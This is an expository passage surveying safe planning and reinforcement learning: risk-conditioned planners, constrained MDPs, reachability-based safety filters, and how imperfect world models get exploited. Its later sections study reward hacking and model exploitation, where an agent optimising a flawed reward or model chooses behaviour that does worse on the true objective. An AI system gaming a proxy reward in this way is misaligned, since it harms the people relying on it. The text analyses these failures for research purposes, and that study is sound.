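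Small changes in the weights had large effects. With a weight of 0.95 for potholes and 1 for grass, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. With the weights swapped, it drove onto the grass to keep well clear of potholes. The Bradley-Terry formula may explain this sensitivity, since lowering a label from 1 to 0.95 changes the desired gap from unbounded to 2.94.

The dangers also affected one another. Reducing the weight for collisions to 0.98 led to more collisions, as expected, but the agent's car also hit slightly more potholes because other cars pushed it into them. A person can rank collisions and potholes separately, but the planner has to choose among trajectories in which a collision often leads to hitting a pothole.

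### A number for how much risk to take

A reward model describes one set of preferences, but the same user may want different things at different times. A surgical robot should usually keep well clear of delicate tissue, but it may need to take a more direct path in an emergency. *MoMo* (Syed, Parimi and Williams, 2026) gives this example and presents a planner with an adjustable level of caution. The user gives a start, a goal and a number $\Delta$ from 0 (most cautious) to 1 (most accepting of risk), and the planner returns a series of waypoints without retraining.

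The number gets its meaning from the training data. Each recorded trajectory has a cost $\delta_t$ at every step, which in most of the experiments rises as the agent gets closer to an obstacle. The trajectory's label is its tail risk, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over its worst steps:

$$\widetilde\Delta=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\delta_t,\qquad \mathcal T=\{t:\delta_t\ge q_{0.9}\}$$

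Here $q_{0.9}$ is the 90th percentile of the step costs. Syed and colleagues then rescale the labels to run from 0 to 1 over the whole dataset. A setting of 0 therefore means "like the most cautious trajectories in the data", which are not necessarily safe.

The label uses the tail of the costs because an average can hide a brief danger. Suppose one car drives for 20 seconds at a constant cost of 0.1 per second, and another has no cost for 18 seconds but then passes close to a wall, at a cost of 0.8 per second for the last 2 seconds. The average costs are 0.10 and 0.08, so the second car looks slightly safer, but the tail risks are 0.1 and 0.8. The formula as written can still miss a shorter danger. If the second car had been near the wall for only 1 second, $q_{0.9}$ would be zero, every step would count as part of the tail, and the label would fall to 0.04.

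MoMo builds on an earlier contrastive planner, which learns by telling pairs of states from the same trajectory apart from unrelated pairs. An encoder $\psi$ produces a latent state, and a matrix $A$ predicts where it leads. In MoMo both depend on $\Delta$, and the score for a present state $s$ and a possible later state $s_+$ is

$$S^\Delta(s,s_+)=\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\big\lVert A_\Delta\psi_\Delta(s)-\psi_\Delta(s_+)\big\rVert^2\Big)$$

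The conditioned encoder uses $\Delta$ to rescale and shift the signals in each of its layers, so a gap between two obstacles can be close to the goal at a risky setting and far from it at a cautious one. The matrix is

$$A_\Delta=A_0+U(\Delta)V(\Delta)^\top$$

where $A_0$ holds what is common to all settings, and $U$ and $V$ are narrow matrices that produce a small correction for the chosen $\Delta$. Syed and colleagues show that with ideal training the score becomes proportional to

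$$\frac{p(s_+|s,\Delta)}{p(s_+)}$$

which is how much more likely the later state is, given the present state and the risk label, than it is in general.

MoMo plans by encoding the start and the goal and solving a set of linear equations for the waypoints between them. It then replaces each waypoint with the closest recorded state. Computing time grows only linearly with the number of waypoints, and MoMo does not search over actions. A separate controller would have to steer the robot from one waypoint to the next.

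### Results in six environments

The six environments were three maps for a moving point, a drone circling a column, a four-legged robot in a simulated home, and a robot arm moving a cube past a divider. For the arm, the label came from the gripper's height instead of the tail risk. The cube's planned path went over the divider at cautious settings and through a slot at risky ones.

The table gives the rank correlation between the user's number and the plan's cost. A correlation of 1 means that a higher number always gave a plan with a higher cost. The simpler method uses the same kind of contrastive planner but adds $\Delta$ to the state as an extra input.

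| Environment | MoMo | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Point among four obstacles | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Point on a map of varying risk | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Point in a simulated home | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Drone | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Four-legged robot in a simulated home | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Robot arm | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Two states from the same trajectory always have the same label. If the label is added to the state, the network can often pick out the matching pair by comparing labels, without learning which states lead to which. MoMo attaches the label only to the question, not to the later state.

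In most environments, MoMo's waypoints were about as accurate as those of the earlier planner, which ignores preferences. Methods that added the label to the state were sometimes much less accurate, with errors up to 38.6 times as large for the four-legged robot. One of these methods had a slightly higher correlation than MoMo on that task (0.87), but its waypoints fitted the recorded movements poorly.

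A high correlation shows that the setting changes the plans in the right order, but not that 0.5 means half as much risk as 1 or that the most cautious plan is cautious enough. The measurements also cover only the cost at the planned waypoints, usually 12, not the cost of a robot's complete journey along them. Syed and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the final step, where the recorded state closest to a safe point may be unsafe if recorded states are sparse.

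### When extra risk buys nothing

MoMo assumes that no trajectory in the data takes extra risk without a matching gain in efficiency. For the moving point and the four-legged robot, Syed and colleagues ensured this by generating the data themselves. Their route planner penalised both long paths and closeness to obstacles, and they varied the weight of the obstacle penalty to produce three or four levels of risk, trading more risk for a shorter path at each level.

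Recordings of real drivers would not be so tidy. Suppose the three routes around the bend have these labels:

| Route | Risk label | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A: own lane | 0 | 12 seconds |
| B: verge | 0.4 | 8 seconds |
| C: opposite lane | 1 | 9 seconds |

A user in a hurry who raises the setting from 0 to 0.4 saves four seconds. Raising it to 1 selects the opposite lane, which is both slower and more dangerous than the verge. This happens because some drivers in the data took that route, and the setting specifies only how much risk a trajectory should have.

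Luck could also make the labels misleading. A trajectory's label records the risk it turned out to involve, much as a return-to-go records the reward an agent turned out to get. If the cost measures closeness to other vehicles, a trajectory in which the driver entered the opposite lane without being able to see ahead, but met nobody, will have a label near 0. A planner trained on many such trips could offer route C as a cautious choice. The obstacles in MoMo's tests don't appear by chance, so they give no evidence about this problem.

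### Learned preferences and a fixed trade-off

In DROPJ, the preferences come from a person's answers, so the researchers didn't have to write a reward for staying on the road. MoMo was trained without anyone judging behaviour. Syed and colleagues chose a cost and computed the labels from it, and the user picks a level of risk within the range in the data. A user who minds scratching the paint but not driving on grass can't express this with MoMo if the cost treats both as closeness to an obstacle. Syed and colleagues suggest replacing the single number with a richer description of the user's preferences.

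DROPJ is harder to adjust after training than MoMo. An engineer who wants a more cautious car can change the label weights and reuse the same answers, but has to retrain the reward model. The weights also have an indirect effect, as the potholes showed. MoMo's user can change the setting and see the new plan immediately.

A reward model learned from comparisons could supply the cost at each step, and MoMo could compute its risk labels from those costs. Neither group has tried this. The combined system would inherit the reward model's mistakes, including any failure to distinguish grass from the colour green, and it would still allow safety to be traded for speed instead of setting a hard limit on risk.

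## Safe outcomes: limits on what may happen

Reward models and penalties both let a planner accept danger to save time, even if the reward model was trained with safety reasons. If the penalty for driving in the opposite lane is 10, the car will do so whenever that saves more than 10 seconds. A limit rules out driving there, however much time it would save.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a large penalty can also fail because the agent's value estimates are poor in an unfamiliar situation.

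### When no penalty matches the limit

Suppose a fence now blocks the verge, and the user will accept up to 2 seconds in the opposite lane. The car can take route A, route C, or a new route, D, which cuts the corner slightly. The last three columns show the travel time plus a penalty for each second in the opposite lane.

| Route | Time | Seconds in opposite lane | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 0.75 | Penalty 1 |
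|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: own lane | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| D: cuts the corner | 11 | 2 | 12 | 12.5 | 13 |
| C: opposite lane | 9 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

A limit of 2 seconds rules out C, and D is faster than A. But no penalty makes the planner choose D. The planner takes C if the penalty is below 0.75 and A if it is above. At exactly 0.75, A and C tie, and D is half a second worse.

On a chart of time against seconds in the opposite lane, D lies above the straight line between A and C, and no fixed penalty can select such a point. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a general weakness of fixed penalties in deep learning. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. Any penalty weight on $\sin x$ below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$,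 which is needlessly strict.

Where a suitable penalty does exist, finding it can take many training runs. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot violated the safety constraint heavily, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to get any reward.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits provide more accountability than penalties. Anyone can check whether a car spent more than 2 seconds in the opposite lane, and raising the limit to 3 is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement just as much but can look like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit softer preferences, such as a smooth ride, and that a system may meet a limit in training but break it on new data.

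### Limits on an average

The usual formalism for limits is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds to an MDP a safety cost $c$, which is never negative, and a budget $d$. The safety cost is separate from the reward, so the agent has two totals to keep track of:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le d$$

$J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ the expected safety cost of an episode. Because the limit applies to an average, some episodes can exceed it by a wide margin. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per trip, a car that crashes once every 100 trips complies. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, although one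 episode in ten has a cost of four times that limit.

They then measured the problem on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a common set of simulated tests, with a cost budget of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten. Across five standard algorithms, this average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. All but one of the policies exceeded the budget even on average. That one had a mean cost of 19, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139, and its return was 2.9 on a task where others earned about 25.

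Stronger limits didn't help on the task that Tetteh and Fleming studied most closely, where hazards were dense. They tried four kinds, including some that acted directly on the worst episodes, and with all four the return fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. But on simulated running robots with a speed limit, several methods brought the tail cost within budget and kept the return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference is how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and successful. A robot can run just below a speed limit, whereas in a navigation task the hazards may lie where it has to go.

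A budget of zero avoids the trouble with averages. Since costs can't be negative, the expected cost is zero only if the policy has no chance of incurring any. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that this is the right way to express "never", and that any positive budget sets an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers a related version in which the limit applies to each step separately.

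But with a budget of zero, the policy must have no possibility of failure. Many learned models assign at least a little probability to every next state, so under such a model no policy meets this requirement, not even one that keeps the vehicle parked. Engineers then have to specify which improbable events they will ignore. For example, they can assume that disturbances such as wind stay within a fixed range, then guard against the worst disturbance in that range.

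### Failed and doomed

A failure set is the set of states that the agent must never enter, such as the positions where a car touches a wall. The agent must also avoid states from which it can no longer stay out of the failure set. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a simulated car that always drives at 1 metre per second and can turn by at most 1.25 radians per second. Its tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 metres, so the car can be too close to a wall to avoid hitting it.

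Suppose this car is heading straight at a long wall, 0.7 metres away. It hasn't failed yet, because it hasn't hit anything. But it can't brake, and even if it turns as hard as it can, it will hit the wall in about 0.85 seconds. The car is doomed, because every course of action leads to the failure set. At 0.9 metres, it could still turn away in time.

A planner that only checks its own plan for collisions can miss this. If the car starts 1.2 metres from the wall and plans half a second ahead, driving straight appears safe because the plan ends 0.7 metres from the wall. By the time a collision appears in the forecast, the car can no longer avoid it. A longer horizon would help here, but engineers would have to know in advance how long to make it.

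Nakamura and colleagues saw the same distinction when a simulated robot arm knocked two blocks. Their system marked the situation as doomed at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the blocks were lying flat at step 28.

### The safety Bellman equation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the doomed states. It starts from a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For the wall, $\ell$ can be the distance in metres. The value of a state is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it behaves as safely as it can, and this value satisfies

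$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the next state, $\ell(s)$ is the current margin, and $\max_a V(f(s,a))$ is the worst future margin if the agent picks its safest action. $V(s)$ is the smaller of these two margins, so it is the worst margin from now on. If it is negative, the agent has already failed or can no longer avoid failing. A car heading straight at the wall from a distance of $x$ metres has a value of $x-0.8$, because a hard turn carries it 0.8 metres forwards before it runs parallel to the wall. At 0.7 metres, the margin is 0.7 but the value is −0.1.

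An ordinary return adds up rewards, which would be the wrong calculation here. Compare two short drives by their margins at five moments:

| Drive | Margins | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the wall, then drives well clear | 0.7, 0.3, −0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| Stays close to the wall | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The drive that hits the wall has the higher sum, because the space afterwards makes up for the collision. The minimum is the value at the worst moment, so nothing that happens later can raise it.

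The equation is awkward to learn from, because it can have many solutions. For a parked car with a margin of 1, it becomes $V=\min\{1,V\}$, which is true of every number up to 1. In 2019 Fisac and colleagues added a discount:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

The parked car's value can now only be 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that $\gamma$ can be read as the probability that the episode continues, and that the values approach the original ones as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

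A smaller $\gamma$ can make a doomed state look safe. Suppose a car's next three margins will be 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1 whatever it does, and the margin never falls below −0.1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value two steps before the collision is about 0.016, just above zero. With $\gamma=0.9999$, it is very close to −0.1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted versions for changing the meaning of reachability in this way and proposes one that preserves the boundary between safe and doomed states.

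A safety filter uses the value to supervise some other policy, which may be a planner, a network that imitates people, or a person with a remote control:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The model predicts the next state.
3. If the value of that state is above a threshold $\epsilon$, the agent carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the agent carries out the safest action it knows, the one with the highest value.

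In theory $\epsilon$ can be zero, but engineers set it higher to allow for errors and delays. The filter doesn't rank the actions that pass.

### Reachability inside a world model

Some failures are easy to see but hard to express as a distance. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They trained a world model on camera images, labelled the images that showed a spill, and trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ to recognise spills from the latent state. They then learned the value function from imagined experience in the world model, which gave them a latent safety filter.

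In one simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. The task policy had learned with a penalty for toppling. The experiment compared this policy alone with the same policy under two filters. One, a CMDP-style filter, estimates the risk of a future violation and overrides any action whose estimated risk exceeds a chosen limit.

| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
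|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row comes from 50 attempts, so the gap between 28% and 20% is only four attempts. The clearer finding is that halving the risk limit made the robot nearly useless and hardly any safer. The reachability equation does not let the arm trade a toppled block for a successful lift, but the arm still toppled a block in 10 of its 50 attempts because the classifier, the world model and the value function are all learned approximations. On the real arm, the filter reduced a weak imitation policy's spills by 64% over 15 grasps, but about a quarter of the grasps still spilled something.

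When the world model is random, Nakamura and colleagues average the value over the possible next states, so a good outcome can again make up for a bad one. Suppose the car can't see whether the opposite lane is clear. If it is clear 90% of the time, with a value of 1, and holds a lorry otherwise, with a value of −1, the average is 0.8 and the filter lets the car pull out. They mention that an engineer could instead average only the worst outcomes, or take the worst of several samples. The version in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the worst disturbance, and would keep the car in its lane.

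Nakamura and colleagues say that the filter can assure safety only within the robot's own representation of the world. When they trained the simulated car's model on data without right turns, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could prevent it.

### AnySafe: a photograph of what to avoid

A latent safety filter has a fixed failure set, so a robot trained not to spill sweets can't later be told to keep them out of one corner of the table. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the limit at test time with an image. The image works like the goal photograph in V-JEPA 2-AC, except that it shows what the robot must avoid.

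The encoder turns the image into a latent state $z_c$. A small network, the failure projector, then converts both $z_c$ and the robot's present state $z$ into vectors $\tilde z_c$ and $\tilde z$ that keep only what matters for the comparison. The margin is their cosine similarity with the sign reversed:

$$\tilde\ell(z;z_c)=-\cos(\tilde z,\tilde z_c)$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and falls to −1 for opposite ones. A state counts as a failure if $\tilde\ell\le\delta$. With $\delta=-0.8$, for example, every state whose similarity to the photograph is at least 0.8 is forbidden.

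The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the data:

1. Someone labels pairs of images that show the same failure, as the user understands it.
2. The system computes $\tilde\ell$ for each of these $N$ pairs and sorts the results from lowest to highest.
3. For a chosen error rate $\alpha$, it sets $\delta$ to the result at position $(1-\alpha)(N+1)$, rounded up.

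With 99 pairs and an error rate $\alpha$ of 10%, $\delta$ is the 90th result. A new pair drawn in the same way as the labelled ones then has at least a 90% chance of falling within the threshold, so the system recognises at least 90% of true matches. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a larger forbidden region.

Agrawal and colleagues picked images at random from the world model's dataset and treated each as something a user might forbid. They used imagined experience to train the value function $V(z;z_c)$ to predict how close the robot would come to each one if it did its best to stay away. They didn't need to fix $\delta$ before training. Subtracting $\delta$ from every margin subtracts it from every minimum, maximum and average in the safety Bellman equation, so the whole value function shifts down by $\delta$. The filter can therefore compare the original value with $\delta$ instead of zero, and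 a user can change the threshold without retraining.

They tested the method on the same kind of simulated car, with a forbidden circle of radius 0.5 metres. The table gives the share of 250 starting states from which the car stayed safe. The car could have stayed safe from all of them.

| Filter | Stayed safe |
|---|---|
| True position, fixed circle | 96.0% |
| True position, any circle | 98.8% |
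| Camera images, fixed circle | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 83.6% |

So AnySafe did about as well as a filter trained for one particular circle. Without the projector, the filter classed 48% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 8% with it. When Agrawal and colleagues recalibrated the threshold for circles of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres.

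A person remotely controlled a real Franka arm to sweep chocolates across a table with a brush. Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 sweeps towards regions shown in different photographs and replayed them with the filter on. AnySafe almost always kept the chocolates outside the forbidden distance, with violations below 2%. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region, did worse when the photograph didn't match their regions. When the photograph showed a region between two of theirs, only AnySafe detected danger.

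Agrawal and colleagues state that the statistical guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the learned value function. Their proof that the threshold carries over assumes a perfect value function, and in practice they assume that its errors are small. In the car test they set $\alpha$ to 0.005, so the system should recognise at least 99.5% of matching pairs. The car still entered the circle from 7.6% of the starting states. To avoid a forbidden state, the system must not only recognise it but also predict, several steps earlier, that the car will soon have no way around it.

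A photograph also doesn't show which of its details matter. Agrawal and colleagues chose these details when they trained the projector, using the positions of the car or of the objects on the table. If a user photographed a cup that had tipped over and spilled, the arm's projector would register the cup's position but probably not the spill. AnySafe also handles only limits that resemble images from the world model's training data.

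### Safe and unsafe states with the same code

All of these filters work on the encoder's output. If the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe one to the same code, the filter has to classify both the same way, so it will misclassify one of them.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, showed that a safety filter can fail when its camera doesn't capture the danger. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter trained on images from an ordinary camera, which shows temperature poorly, failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera never failed.

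In another test, the arm tipped an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill after it happened but not whether the bottle was full. In more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted that a spill was unlikely. A touch sensor on the finger nearly eliminated this error. Kim and colleagues also improved the safety of camera-only robots by using the extra sensors during training, though the robots became more cautious.

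A world model can lose such information without making any detectable error. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system described by two numbers, where the encoder keeps only the first in its code. The second number never affects the first, but the system becomes less safe as it grows. If the second number starts at zero, it stays there and the system is always safe, but if it starts even slightly above zero, it grows by itself and the system becomes less safe without limit. The codes and actions are identical in both cases and the model predicts the codes perfectly, so no monitor that relies on them can detect the danger. When the missing quantity shrinks toward zero instead of growing, an extra safety margin is enough. The size of the margin depends partly on the fiber defect, which is the most that safety can drop from a chosen reference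 state to another state with the same code.

Engineers can't normally compute that margin, because it requires the true state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a measure that needs only recorded actions labelled safe or hazardous. They group recordings with similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recordings whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

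For example, if one cell holds 40 safe recordings and 1 hazard, and another holds 60 safe recordings and no hazards, the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the whole first cell to exclude the hazard. In general, the overlap is the smallest share of safe recordings such a filter can refuse while accepting no hazards, and it achieves this minimum by refusing only the cells that contain hazards. A filter with a trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so for that filter the overlap is an indication, not a strict minimum.

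They compared three existing designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block whose position changed each time. Only the camera showed the block. In the first row of the table, a classifier reads the latent state of an unchanged world model. In the second, the safety labels also help train the world model. In the third, a separate encoder learns from the safety labels alone and works alongside an unchanged world model. Conformal calibration set every filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

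| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals it could have reached, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder, those figures fell to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed fewer wall contacts still, largely because they stopped the ball so often.

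Mootz and colleagues also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model distinguished none of the pairs, even though the block was plainly visible in the images. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised this to 10%, and the separate encoder distinguished 86%.

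The column on block hazards shows that the conformal guarantee has a weakness similar to that of expected cost. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended. But the filter on the ordinary world model met this target mostly by recognising walls, and it accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. The overall figure would have misled a user who cared about the block.

The results come from one maze and one world model, and the overlap depends on how finely the cells divide the data. With twice as many cells, the overlap fell to between 84% and 86% for the first design and to 37% for the third, so the order stayed the same. Another limitation is that the guarantee applies to random actions like those in the recordings, and a planner's actions may be different. A separate encoder can recover what the world model dropped from the image, but it couldn't have measured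 the temperature of the wax.

### Worthless outcomes and unnamed hazards

A limit that forbids the verge and the opposite lane leaves the car with route A, but it also allows the car to stay parked or to creep forwards in its own lane for an hour. All of these satisfy the limit equally, and most are useless to someone who wants to arrive. In the maze, the filter on the ordinary world model left the ball short of a reachable goal in 61% of episodes, without any contact. The user still needs a cost function, a goal or a task policy to choose among the permitted outcomes.

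Users can also forget a hazard. If their only photograph of a forbidden outcome shows the car in the opposite lane, the car may still drive on the verge, just as it may when a cost function has no term for grass. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) extends latent filters to situations outside the world model's training data, and other filters adapt to the model's prediction errors. Neither approach keeps the car off the verge if the training data covers the verge well and the model predicts it correctly, because nobody has forbidden driving on grass.

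Putting too many outcomes in the failure set causes a different problem. Suppose a tree has fallen across the car's lane, and the user has forbidden both of the other routes. The car can only wait, even with an ambulance behind it. If the user had set penalties instead, the car would have weighed crossing the verge against the delay and might have driven over the grass. With a limit, a user who wants the car to move aside for an ambulance has to include that exception in the definition of the failure set beforehand.

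## When the model is wrong about what is possible

A user can describe exactly what they want and still get a bad plan, because the planner applies the description to the model's predictions. Suppose the car's reward is 1 for arriving safely and 0 otherwise, and its passenger cares about nothing else. The fence still blocks the verge, which leaves routes A and C.

| Route | Model's chance of arriving safely | True chance |
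|---|---|---|
| A: own lane | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C: opposite lane | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The planner chooses C, and the passenger arrives safely 70% of the time instead of 95%. A model could make this mistake if its recordings of route C all came from early mornings, when few lorries use the road. If the predictions were correct, the same planner with the same reward would choose A. Conditioning on success can also make an agent too optimistic, even when the model is perfect.

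### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formal definition of this failure, which it calls model exploitation. Let $J_P(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when $P$ describes the transitions. Two transition models $P$ and $\hat P$ are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies with

$$J_P(\pi)>J_P(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\hat P}(\pi')>J_{\hat P}(\pi)$$

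If $\pi$ always takes route A and $\pi'$ always takes route C, their true returns are 0.95 and 0.70, but the model estimates 0.95 and 0.99, which reverses their order. An error affects the planner's choice only if it changes this order, whatever its size. A model that gave C a chance of 0.90 would be wrong by 0.20, but the planner would still choose A. If C's true chance were 0.94, overestimating it by 0.02 would be enough to make the planner choose wrongly.

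The definition adapts the first formal definition of reward hacking, from Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov's *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises an imperfect reward and does badly on the true one. In their definition, the transitions are fixed, and two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This can happen even when the agent's model is perfect, as when a car crosses the verge because its cost function has no term for grass.

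Skalse and colleagues call a stated reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. They show that leaving out some terms of the true reward and keeping the rest correct usually doesn't make a stated reward unhackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, argues that the requirement is too strict to be useful. It also points out that few people would call it hacking when optimising the exact opposite of the true reward lowers the true return, because nobody would have chosen that reward as a stand-in.

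Their alternative considers only stated rewards that correlate with the true one under a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the behaviour of ordinary drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the condition for hacking as

$$J_R(\pi^*_{\tilde R})<J_R(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi^*_{\tilde R}$ is the best policy for the stated reward $\tilde R$. This compares the policy an optimiser would actually produce with a sensible standard, and ignores reversals between policies that nobody would use. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the stricter kind of definition, and suggests measures based on correlation as future work.

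### Why almost any error reverses some ranking

Suppose the car now drives round two bends on separate trips and earns a reward of 1 for each safe arrival. Taking route C instead of A lowers the true chance of arriving safely by 0.25 at the first bend and by 0.10 at the second. In the model, it lowers that chance by 0.05 at both. A policy can mix the routes, for example by taking C on 40% of trips.

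| Policy | True loss | Loss according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| C on 40% of trips at the first bend, otherwise A | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| C on 60% of trips at the second bend, otherwise A | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The second policy is better, but the model ranks the first one higher. To avoid every such reversal, the model needs only the correct proportions between the losses, not their correct values. Losses of 0.05 and 0.02 would give the right order for every pair of policies, because 0.05 is 2.5 times 0.02, just as 0.25 is 2.5 times 0.10.

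The general theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works in a similar way. For any policy and any transition model, some small change to the action probabilities raises the expected return fastest. If the direction of that change differs between two models, then some other small change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, which gives a reversed pair. The models can avoid reversed pairs only if the directions match everywhere, in which case they rank all policies identically.

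The theorem excludes models under which every policy has the same return. It applies to any policy set containing an open set, meaning that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly without taking it outside the set. On such a set, two models that rank policies differently must rank at least one pair in opposite orders. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that nearly always take the same action in each state, doesn't prevent this reversal. If one policy took C on only 0.4% of trips at the first bend and the other took it on only 0.6% at the second, the model would still rank them wrongly, although their true returns would differ by only 0.0004.

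The results differ when an agent chooses from a finite list of policies. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that such a list always allows some unhackable reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward (the later paper adds a minor condition that their proof needed). No such guarantee holds for transition models. In the counterexample, one of three policies earns the reward in every state, one in half the states, and one in none. Their order is the same whatever the transitions are, so no two models rank them differently. No model is exploitable either, so the counterexample doesn't show that choosing from a finite list is dangerous.

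### Recasting a wrong model as a wrong reward

The same paper proves that someone could describe any case of model exploitation as reward hacking. Take the true transitions and a reversed pair, where $\pi$ is really better and the model prefers $\pi'$. Then define a new reward as the difference between their visit counts:

$$R'(s,a)=F^{\pi'}(s,a)-F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

This reward is positive where $\pi'$ spends more time than $\pi$ and negative where it spends less. If we ignore discounting and crashes, the car spends 12 seconds in its own lane on route A, and 5 seconds in its own lane and 4 in the opposite lane on route C. The new reward is therefore −7 for each second in the car's own lane and +4 for each second in the opposite lane. A scores −84 and C scores −19, so a planner with a perfect model and this strange reward would also choose C.

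The construction reproduces the mistake only for the chosen pair, and nobody would write such a reward. But it shows that an engineer can't tell from a bad choice alone whether the model or the reward was at fault.

The reverse construction isn't always possible. Suppose one reward function rewards the car for signalling left and another rewards it for signalling right, whatever happens on the road. They rank "always signal left" and "always signal right" in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. A mistake about the transitions could not produce that reversal, because neither reward depends on where the car goes.

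### How far ahead it is safe to plan

Since a designer may not mind tiny reversals, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines $\varepsilon$-exploitation, which counts a reversal only if both models see a gap larger than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event after a single action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps. No $\varepsilon$-exploitation can occur if the effective horizon is at most

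$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

| Model error $\delta$ | Safe horizon for $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Safe horizon for $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 steps | 4.2 steps |
| 0.01 | 3.7 steps | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | 10.6 steps | 32.6 steps |

The paper also gives a simpler rule, that any horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ is safe. Planning ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model with about a hundredth of the error.

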